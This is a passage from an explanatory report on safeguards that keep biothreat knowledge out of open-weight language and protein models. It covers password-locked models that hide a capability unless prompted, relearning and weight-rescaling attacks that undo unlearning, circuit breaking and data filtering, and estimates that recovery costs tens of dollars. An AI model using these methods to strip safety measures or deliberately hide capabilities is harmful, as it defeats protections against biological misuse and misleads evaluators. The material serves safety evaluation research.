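Those figures support using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate, but they don't guarantee that the estimate will be cautious. On the original model, the best prompt attack reached 75%, higher than the best tampering attack at 71%. All 65 models derive from the same Llama model, so others may behave differently.

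### Password-locked models

When an attack on an unlearned model fails, the knowledge may be absent or the attack may be too weak. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models that certainly had the capability. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One seven-billion-parameter programming model wrote code like a one-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password.

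A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical prompts for the task, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get good answers. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the missing ability. A password-locked model possesses the capability but doesn't exhibit it to someone without the password.

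Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password, and counted how many answers it took to restore performance. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example often restored most of it, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. The 628 questions in the held-out-facts test therefore seem a reasonable number.

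Training on one easily recognised group of problems also unlocked others, including capabilities behind a different password. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but short of its own full ability, however many examples it received. This is a problem when testing a model that is better at a task than the people available to demonstrate it. If testers can at least recognise good answers, they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model for them. This often recovers most of the performance, but only when the starting examples are good enough.

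Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than some unlearned ones. A locked model still performs at full strength when the prompt contains the password, so everything the capability needs is intact. Unlearning may damage some of this and leave the rest, as RMU seems to have done with the influenza mutation. Recovering the answers could then take more than a few examples, even though much of the information survives.

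### What a failed attack proves

If retraining a model on some of the facts it was trained to forget also brings back held-out facts that can't be inferred from them, the held-out facts were still in the weights. If they don't come back, the tester knows only that this amount and kind of retraining did not recover them.

In some cases, a failed attack would have wrongly suggested that the knowledge was gone. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an informal post, reports that removing a direction from the activations recovered knowledge from some unlearned models, but it could not confirm any recovery from one made with gradient difference. Yet Che and colleagues used fine-tuning to raise the biology score of their own gradient-difference model from 25% to 67%. RepNoise is supposed to make such fine-tuning difficult, but Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of learning rates and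 training lengths and matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model.

A report of a failed relearning attack is useful only if it gives the number and quality of the examples, the number of training steps, the learning rates, and which weights the attacker changed. It should also show whether the same attack worked on a model known to have the knowledge. If an attack recovers the knowledge from a password-locked model with four examples but recovers none from an unlearned model with 4,000, the developer has decent evidence that the unlearned model's knowledge is either gone or much better hidden. Without such a comparison, the attack may have failed only because the tester chose a bad learning rate.

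### Methods built to resist relearning

Researchers have since tried to make unlearning withstand this kind of attack. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed distilling the unlearned model, which means training a new network with random initial weights on its outputs. Knowledge that the first model holds but never expresses should not transfer to the new one. The developer has to pay for training a second network, and any knowledge that still appears in the unlearned model's outputs could transfer.

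Three methods from 2026 keep the original network and change how unlearning alters it. The table shows each method's WMDP biology score after an attack, alongside another method's result under the same attack. The three studies used different models and attacks, so these scores can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Attack | Score after attack | Another method after the same attack | General ability |
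|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor component unlearning, combined with two other techniques | Fine-tuning on 80% of the questions, testing on the rest | 26.4% | 58.8% (one of those techniques alone) | MMLU fell from 65.1% to 64.5% |
| Dual-constrained erasure | Light fine-tuning on 20% of the forget set | 32.5% | 52.4% (gradient ascent) | MMLU fell from 66.6% to 62.8% |
| Gradient sealing | Fine-tuning all weights on separate documents | 34.1% | 34.8% (RMU) | At least 95% of the reference score |

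**Minor components.** Xiao and colleagues start from the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between texts, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly shifts activations along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of this shift. Under a simplified account of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses in direction k is roughly

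1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction, T is now the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has variance 100, another has variance 1, and c is 0.003. After ten steps, relearning has reversed 95% of the change in the first direction and 3% in the second. The second would need 1,000 steps to reach 95%. Xiao and colleagues add that the minor directions hold details peculiar to individual texts, so training on related texts pulls them in conflicting ways and may never restore them.

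Their method removes the average activation and the most dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts on the minor directions. Adding it to RMU lowered the biology score after the attack only from 49.8% to 48.7%. The best result also uses MLP breaking, which turns the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original direction, and CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which filters out of each update what dangerous and harmless texts have in common. MLP breaking alone left a score of 58.8% after the attack. Adding CIR lowered this to 29.7%, and adding the new method lowered it to 26.4%, close to the score expected from guessing.

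On cybersecurity, Xiao and colleagues report that adding their method to the other two cut the score's rise during the attack from 17.0 points to 5.7. Half of that improvement comes from a higher score before the attack, and the other half from a 5.6-point drop in the final score, to 31.6%. This is the most convincing of the three results because their attack is the held-out-facts test. They leave prompt attacks and compression of the weights to later work.

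**Dual-constrained erasure.** Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, blame shallow unlearning on weights that originally had no part in producing the dangerous answer. Training turns these weights into suppressors, and later fine-tuning easily disturbs them. The method therefore multiplies each proposed weight change by two factors:

1 ÷ (1 + αf) and 1 ÷ (1 + βh)

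Here f measures how sensitive the model's predictions on harmless text are to a given weight, and h is 0 if that weight pushes the model towards the dangerous answer and 1 if it doesn't. With β set to 20, a weight that doesn't push the model towards the dangerous answer gets about a twentieth of its normal change, so training mainly changes the weights that do.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the biology score rose only from 31.9% to 32.5% under attack. But the attack was light. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and it made three passes over a fifth of the forget set. It did raise the score from 37.6% to 52.4% in a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which increases the error on the forget set, so the attack can recover weakly hidden knowledge. CIR reached 33.4% under the same attack, less than a point worse than the new method, and did slightly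 better on cybersecurity. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the model refused 93.9% of prompt-based attacks, and 91.7% after retraining.

**Gradient sealing.** Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make these gradients small for dangerous text. They briefly fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on such text and note which units in the network receive larger inputs as it learns. They then train the original model to push those inputs far below zero, where each unit's response curve is almost flat. At an input of −6, the curve is about a fortieth as steep as at zero, so little of the gradient gets through.

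In practice the seal is partial. On one model, the average slope at the selected units fell by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on harmless text. The method beat RMU on biology by less than a point. The attack also looks weak, since after 125 steps it had raised RMU's score only to 34.8%, whereas Che and colleagues got an RMU model to 57% in at most 16 steps. The model matters too, but Deeb and Roger used the same base model, Zephyr-7B, and recovered most of the accuracy lost in its published RMU version. They retrained on questions rather than documents, which may explain part of the difference.

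Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether sealing can stop a model from learning facts about invented authors that it never knew. Without any defence, their largest model, with nine billion weights, scored 90.9% on a measure of how well it reproduced the forbidden facts after five passes of fine-tuning. With sealing, it scored 92.9% if the attacker's facts differed from the defender's, and 45.1% if they were the same. For that model, sealing protected only the facts that the defender had used to build the seal.

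## Deep Ignorance: a language model trained without biothreat text

Unlearning starts with a model that already has dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring it by removing the relevant documents from the training data and training from scratch. They wanted a safeguard that would still work after someone had downloaded the weights. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a group that builds and publishes open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Researchers outside large companies rarely run such experiments because they are expensive. Each model took about five days to train on 128 specialised chips, and the computing contract for all the pre-training came to $476,000.

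### A keyword list and a classifier

Most of the training text came from about 410 million web documents, and screening them all with a large language model would have taken far too much compute. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran a simple keyword search over everything and used a slower classifier only on the documents it flagged.

Deep Ignorance built its keyword list by having a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set and then check each term for relevance to biological risk. Removing terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers left 6,178. The list includes obvious choices such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but also terms such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies" that appear in a lot of harmless medical writing. The search flagged any document with at least two of the terms, about 8%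 of the web documents.

The classifier was ModernBERT, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise biothreat-related text. The forget set contains only scientific papers, but the same facts appear online in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, articles and exams to give the classifier more varied training examples. The classifier scored each part of a document between 0 and 1. They rejected a document if any part scored above 0.0105, so every part had to look almost certainly harmless.

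Building both stages and running them on all the text took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About half of that went to generating examples for the classifier.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword search caught 98% of those with biothreat-related content, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The filters removed, for example, a news report about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of COVID.

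### Models that differ only in their data

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were half web text and half selected material, such as academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of following instructions. O'Brien and colleagues included plenty of science in the last 50 billion so that the unfiltered model would have a good chance of learning the biology.

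The "strong" filter in Deep Ignorance used only the keyword search and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The "weak" filter did the same for the web documents, but in the final phase it used the classifier to restore some flagged documents, so it removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The filters differ less than their names suggest, because the two models were trained on the same kind of text for the first 500 billion tokens.

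The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text a second time to reach 550 billion tokens. All other settings were identical, so differences in the models' knowledge should come from the missing documents, apart from some random variation between training runs.

### Guessing from the answers

An ordinary WMDP score reflects both knowledge of biology and skill at taking tests, so a model can do well without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger language models the four possible answers without the question, the models still picked the right one between 50% and 55% of the time.

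Deep Ignorance uses two corrected versions of the test. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which leaves 868. The second is a cloze test, in which the model reads only the question and the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation. Because the model never sees the options together, this version leaves out questions with answers such as "all of the above", and has 1,076 questions.

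The cloze test adjusts for length because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Suppose a model gives each token in a two-token answer a probability of 0.2, and each token in a four-token answer a probability of 0.3. The shorter answer has the higher total probability (0.04 versus 0.0081), but the test counts the longer one as the model's choice because its probability per token is higher.

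The corrections make a big difference. The strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full set of questions, which would suggest that it still had a good deal of biothreat knowledge, but it scored 24.4% on the cloze test, no better than guessing.

Dropping 405 questions may also have removed some that test real knowledge. In one of them, the correct option is a true statement about an influenza enzyme and the others are false, so a model that knows virology could pick it without seeing the question. The cloze test keeps questions like this, which makes it the better measure of the two.

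Filtering might also have made the models worse at multiple choice by removing practice questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one nearly 99,000 extra practice questions, which they had screened with the keyword search. Both models improved by about two percentage points, and the gap between them hardly changed.

### Scores before fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's activations on harmful text. They also tested circuit breaking with latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model while an attacker disturbs its activations. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, as reported in EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and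 reading.

| Model | WMDP biology, 868 questions | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking and LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 58.0 |

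Filtering did about as well as circuit breaking on the cloze test and worse on multiple choice. It did little harm to general ability. The weak filter's higher average is probably not a real benefit, because nearly all of the increase comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test dropped by 16 points during the final phase of training, so the test seems unstable.

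A much lighter filter achieved more than half of the strong filter's reduction in the cloze score, lowering it to 29.4%. It used the same two stages but rejected a document only if the classifier's score was above 0.5, and it removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of those in the final phase. A more accurate filter might therefore keep most of the harmless medical text that the strong filter removed.

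The prompt attacks gave mixed results. Filtered models generally held up better than models with circuit breaking against GCG, the automated prompt search. But this was a light attack, since the search ran for only 20 steps, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) report in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*. Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt began with 16 worked questions and answers, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also gave good protection against this attack.

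An attack that directly disturbed the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but was less successful on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing from the options.

### Fine-tuning on biothreat papers

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on WMDP's biology forget set, which includes the papers behind the test questions. They made two passes, totaling 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice training all the weights and twice training only the weights that LoRA adds.

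Unlike Deeb and Roger's test, which looks for hidden facts by training the model on unrelated ones, this attack uses training text that can teach the answers directly. A filtered model has little to recover, so the attack mainly measures how quickly the model can learn the subject.

The circuit-breaking models soon returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models improved much more slowly and did not catch up. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an article about the paper, reports that all the models improved during the attack and that the filtered ones were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one afterward. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores as curves without listing the final values.

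Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) read the same curves less favourably. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they write that up to 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, for less than $100. Both accounts could be right if the attack raised the filtered models to roughly the unfiltered model's original score, while also raising the unfiltered model's score enough to keep it ahead. The attacker would then have undone the filter, but would still have done better to start with an unfiltered model.

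O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 can easily run thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding good training text, which they think could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work. They did not test how the quality of the text affects the attack. A filter that finds dangerous documents can also help someone collect them, and O'Brien and colleagues decided not to publish the documents they had removed.

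*Deep Ignorance* puts filtering's advantage over circuit breaking at more than tenfold. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with another unlearning method, RMU. They filtered medical text and measured how much fine-tuning it took to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. When they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, undoing the filtering took 13 times as many. The two studies differ in subject, measure and unlearning method, so the tenfold figure may not carry over to other cases.

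Fine-tuning on harmless text gives clearer evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' biology scores did not rise, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as Che and colleagues had found with other unlearning methods. Someone who adapts a filtered model for ordinary office work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge by accident.

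### The same model with rescaled weights

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing knowledge explains the slow recovery. They fine-tuned the released unfiltered and strongly filtered models on WMDP biology for 293 steps. On held-out questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the filtered one 45.3%. They then rewrote the weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged and repeated the fine-tuning.

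A language model determines which earlier words are relevant by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. If someone doubles every query and halves every key, the products stay the same, but fine-tuning affects the model differently. Suppose a query weight is 2 and a key weight is 3, so their product is 6, and training raises it. In ordinary gradient descent, each weight changes in proportion to the other. With a step size of 0.01, the query weight rises by 0.03 and the key weight by 0.02, which makes the product 6.13.

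Multiplying the query weight by 8 and dividing the key weight by 8 gives 16 and 0.375, whose product is still 6. The same step now raises the key weight by 0.16 and the query weight by about 0.004, and the product rises to 8.56.

With this eightfold rescaling, the filtered model reached 54.0% on the held-out questions. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the unfiltered model in the opposite direction, by a factor of 24, and it reached 42.7%, below the original filtered model's score. They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once testers account for rescaling.

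That conclusion seems too strong. The rescaled filtered model still finished six points below the ordinary unfiltered one, and a fair comparison would give both models whatever rescaling helps the attacker most. The attack was also short and used plain gradient descent. Many people fine-tune with methods that adjust the step size for each weight, which may reduce the effect. But the experiment shows that the number of steps needed to undo a filter depends partly on choices that take the attacker almost no effort.

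### Dangerous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still read biothreat text that appears in its prompt. To test how this affects safety, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

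The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. EleutherAI compares the open-book test to giving the model a search tool that always finds the right document. Keeping a paper out of the training data therefore does little to stop a model from using it once a user or a search tool supplies it.

Circuit breaking helps because it disrupts the model's activations on biothreat text even when that text is in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. However, an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model to remove the circuit breaking and then supply the abstract in the prompt. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this combination.

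A company that hosts its own model could take advantage of the same weakness. It could keep dangerous biology out of the weights and let only trusted researchers connect the model to a database of the missing papers, so those researchers would lose little from the filtering.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger from supplied text, arguing that an attacker with a search tool could read the documents directly. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a collection of informal posts, calls this a mistake that came from focusing too much on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien can code and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock, so someone who already has the right papers might also gain a lot from a capable model. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the original paper made filtering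 look too good.

### Teaching the models false facts

O'Brien and colleagues also tried giving a filtered model wrong information, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. They had Claude rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms but still looked plausible to a non-expert. In their example, the anthrax bacterium becomes "cone-shaped" and grows in orange, square colonies. The other version replaced the biothreat information with muddled high-school biology. They mixed these documents into the final phase of training.

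Training on the false documents slightly slowed learning during the fine-tuning attack, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, it often raised the models' scores. The documents could not have taught the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became more familiar with biology in general and got better at guessing.

Another possible problem is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors probably did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with artificial documents, so a more careful version of this method might work better.

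### Harmful habits and stronger models

Filtering seems to work less well against harmful behaviour that requires little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of another research group's models, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for habits such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. This is plausible, though the evidence on habits comes from very small models.

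The main models are also weak. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scored 72.4%. On the cloze test, the unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the filters to keep out. A leading model trains on far more text, so it has more chances to learn from documents that a filter misses.

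EleutherAI says the models do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves, because they had no training after the final phase. Researchers can therefore test whether the models know facts, but not whether filtering would stop a model from planning an experiment or correcting a failed one.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are also too weak to show whether a better reasoner could work out the missing facts from harmless ones, a worry that Barez and colleagues raise about unlearning. One reader of O'Brien's posts argued that preventing this would mean damaging the general reasoning that makes a model useful. O'Brien now expects that aggressive filtering may work for a while and then fail as models improve.

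## Protein models trained without viral data: what recovery costs

*Deep Ignorance* tested models of only one size, so it could not show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Specialised biology models are small enough for researchers to train many versions. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published an experiment on protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained each size with and without viral proteins, then measured how much computation it took to undo the filtering and converted the result into dollars.

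Developers of biology models already rely on data filtering as a safeguard. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives). *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI's plain-language account of the experiment, reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

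Earlier tests gave some reason for doubt. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning quickly recovered excluded viral knowledge in some cases. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability fine-tuning had restored.

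### What a protein language model does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. ESM-2, the design that Maiwald and colleagues used, learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string. Evolution has weeded out most chains that don't work, so a model that predicts well has learned something about which chains work.

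The first test measures how well a model predicts hidden letters in proteins it has not seen. The error, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct letter, averaged over the protein. Blind guessing among 20 letters gives an error of 3.0 nats. An error of 1.05 nats corresponds to a probability of about 35% for the correct letter.

The second test concerns mutations. If a model gives the original letter at a position a probability of 0.4 and a mutant letter 0.1, the mutation scores ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4) = −1.39, which suggests that it harms the protein. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. This test is probably the closest of the three to misuse, since someone redesigning a virus would want to know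 which changes it tolerates. The third test is to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

The training data came from a public database of about 49.5 million sequences. Maiwald and colleagues made four filtered versions, with each broader filter also removing everything the narrower ones removed.

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
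| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses, plus other proteins that resemble viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, whatever its size. They had the budget for only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 versions at 3 billion weights.

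### Larger models lose more

The next table compares the tier 1 models with unfiltered models of the same size, on viral proteins only.

| Weights | Rise in prediction error (nats) | Change in mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 nats means the model's probability for the correct letter is typically about 16% lower. The changes in mutation correlation for the three smallest models are too small to distinguish from chance.

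The gap widens because unfiltered models improve much more on viral proteins as they grow than filtered ones do. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at ranking viral mutations, but 99% as much at ranking non-viral ones. Filtering changed the prediction error on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. In the folding test, the largest tier 1 model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on others.

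Rathi and Radford found the same trend in language models trained without medical text. They expressed the loss as a slowdown, meaning how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model that was equally good at medical text. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was around 30-fold when they removed whole documents and more than 7,000-fold when they removed individual tokens. They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses.

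Training for longer also seems to widen the gap. In the 650-million-weight model with the tier 0 filter, the extra error on viral proteins grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps to 0.147 after 150,000, when the experiment stopped. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, so the gap might be even wider in a fully trained model.

### One family of viruses

The effect varied widely between viral families, which the averages don't show. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in error in the largest tier 1 model. Its mutation correlation fell by 0.342 across six laboratory datasets, which account for roughly half of the total drop across all 31 viral datasets. The correlation fell by only 0.018 for the influenza family, and Retroviridae was the only family for which Maiwald and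 colleagues could be confident of any drop.

Retroviruses were also the family the unfiltered models predicted best, at 1.05 nats in the largest model compared with 1.64 for the next family. Filtering can't remove an ability the model would not have had without it. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so filtering the training data of a better design might affect more families. For now, the experiment is poor evidence that filtering would keep a model from helping with influenza.

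Broader filtering brought diminishing returns. In models with 650 million weights, tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3 but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. When the filter covered only some virus families, the models got worse mainly on those families.

### From operations to dollars

To undo the filtering, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 434,907 viral sequences for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a model as recovered at the first checkpoint where it did at least as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. The unfiltered model got no extra training, so this target is easier to reach than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where both models went through the attack.

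They estimated the number of arithmetic operations as

(6N + 12Lsd) × D

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers, s is the maximum sequence length and d is the number of activations per token in each layer. The first term is the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token. The second covers the work of comparing tokens with one another, and it overstates the cost somewhat because most proteins are shorter than the maximum.

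For the largest model this comes to about 18 billion operations per token. The full 5,000 steps use 1.31 billion tokens, or about 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, and Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an attacker would achieve 34% of that:

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,000 seconds, or about 20 hours

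At $4 an hour, recovery costs $79. Under the lower estimate of 14 exaFLOPs, it takes 12 hours and costs $47. The range is wide because this model was scored at only four checkpoints, and it recovered somewhere between two of them.

The table applies the same conversion to the other model sizes. It shows the cost of restoring the tier 0 models' predictions on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses, the slowest group to recover at 650 million weights.

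| Weights | ExaFLOPs | H100 time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under 2 minutes | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 14–22 minutes | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 hours | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 hours | $47–79 |

Restoring the ability to rank mutations was cheaper, at less than $25 for the largest model. Estimated the same way, training that model from scratch would cost about $19,000, so the attacker pays less than half a percent of that.

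Recovery slightly raised the error on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million weights. This increase was larger than the change caused by filtering, but less than a tenth of the viral gap that fine-tuning closed in the worst-affected group. It would hardly matter to an attacker interested in viruses, who could keep a copy of the original model for everything else.

The recovered model also performed about as well as the unfiltered one after further training. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest version of each on laboratory measurements of mutations, their scores on viral proteins finished within 0.001 of each other. The recovered model still fell short on some individual datasets. After the full 5,000 steps, its correlation remained more than 0.05 below the unfiltered model's on at most two of 45 viral datasets, and the largest gap was 0.136.

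### Ten thousand steps or fifty dollars

Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four runs. They estimated that a single run that trains all the weights takes close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. This is consistent with the amount of computation required. At six operations per weight per token, training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or a little over 10 hours at the speed assumed for the H100.

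How strong this result looks therefore depends on whether it is measured in steps or dollars. Most earlier safeguards gave way within a few hundred steps, so a filter that holds out for up to 10,000 is a large improvement. But 100 steps cost about 50 cents, and 10,000 cost $50. Counting steps is fair for comparing two defences under the same attack, but the price is more informative for deciding whether to publish weights. Computing cost alone doesn't give either model much protection.

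Fifty dollars covers only one run, though. It doesn't include the cost of failed attempts, finding the data or paying someone who knows how to do the work. The filtered language models also still performed worse than the unfiltered one after the same attack.

### Does recovery get harder with scale?

The dollar cost of recovery rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Cost grew nine- to sixteenfold between 150 million and 650 million weights, but only three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion, although both steps multiply the size by a little over four. If cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, recovering a model 100 times larger than the biggest one here would cost $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not an organised group. Any such projection is a rough guess because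 there was only one training run per model.

Part of the rise occurs because a bigger model needs more compute to process each token. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models also need a larger share of their training data to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that they need a smaller share.

Both findings could be correct, because the two experiments scaled pre-training data differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more of it, as developers usually do, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose a model ten times larger needs three times as many tokens to recover. As a share of pre-training data, the tokens needed would fall to three-tenths of the earlier figure if that data also grew tenfold, but would triple if it stayed the same.

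The evidence for a growing share is also weak for the largest models. Training on a token takes 4.1 times as many operations in the 3-billion-weight model as in the 650-million-weight one. After adjusting for that difference, the larger model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens and the smaller one between 0.9 and 1.05 billion, so the larger model may have needed fewer. Maiwald and colleagues also used one learning rate for every size, whereas Rathi and Radford chose the best one for each model. A careful attacker would also choose the best rate for each model and might need less compute.

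### The missing data and the missing skill

These figures all assume that the attacker already has the right data. That assumption is realistic for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but it may not be for text about weapons.

An attacker can recover some of the missing capability even without viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest tier 0 model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in ranking viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral datasets. Fine-tuning the *Deep Ignorance* models on Wikipedia had no such effect, perhaps because mutation measurements from different proteins have more in common than encyclopedia articles and virology do. The unfiltered protein model also improved with the same training, and the filtered one never caught up.

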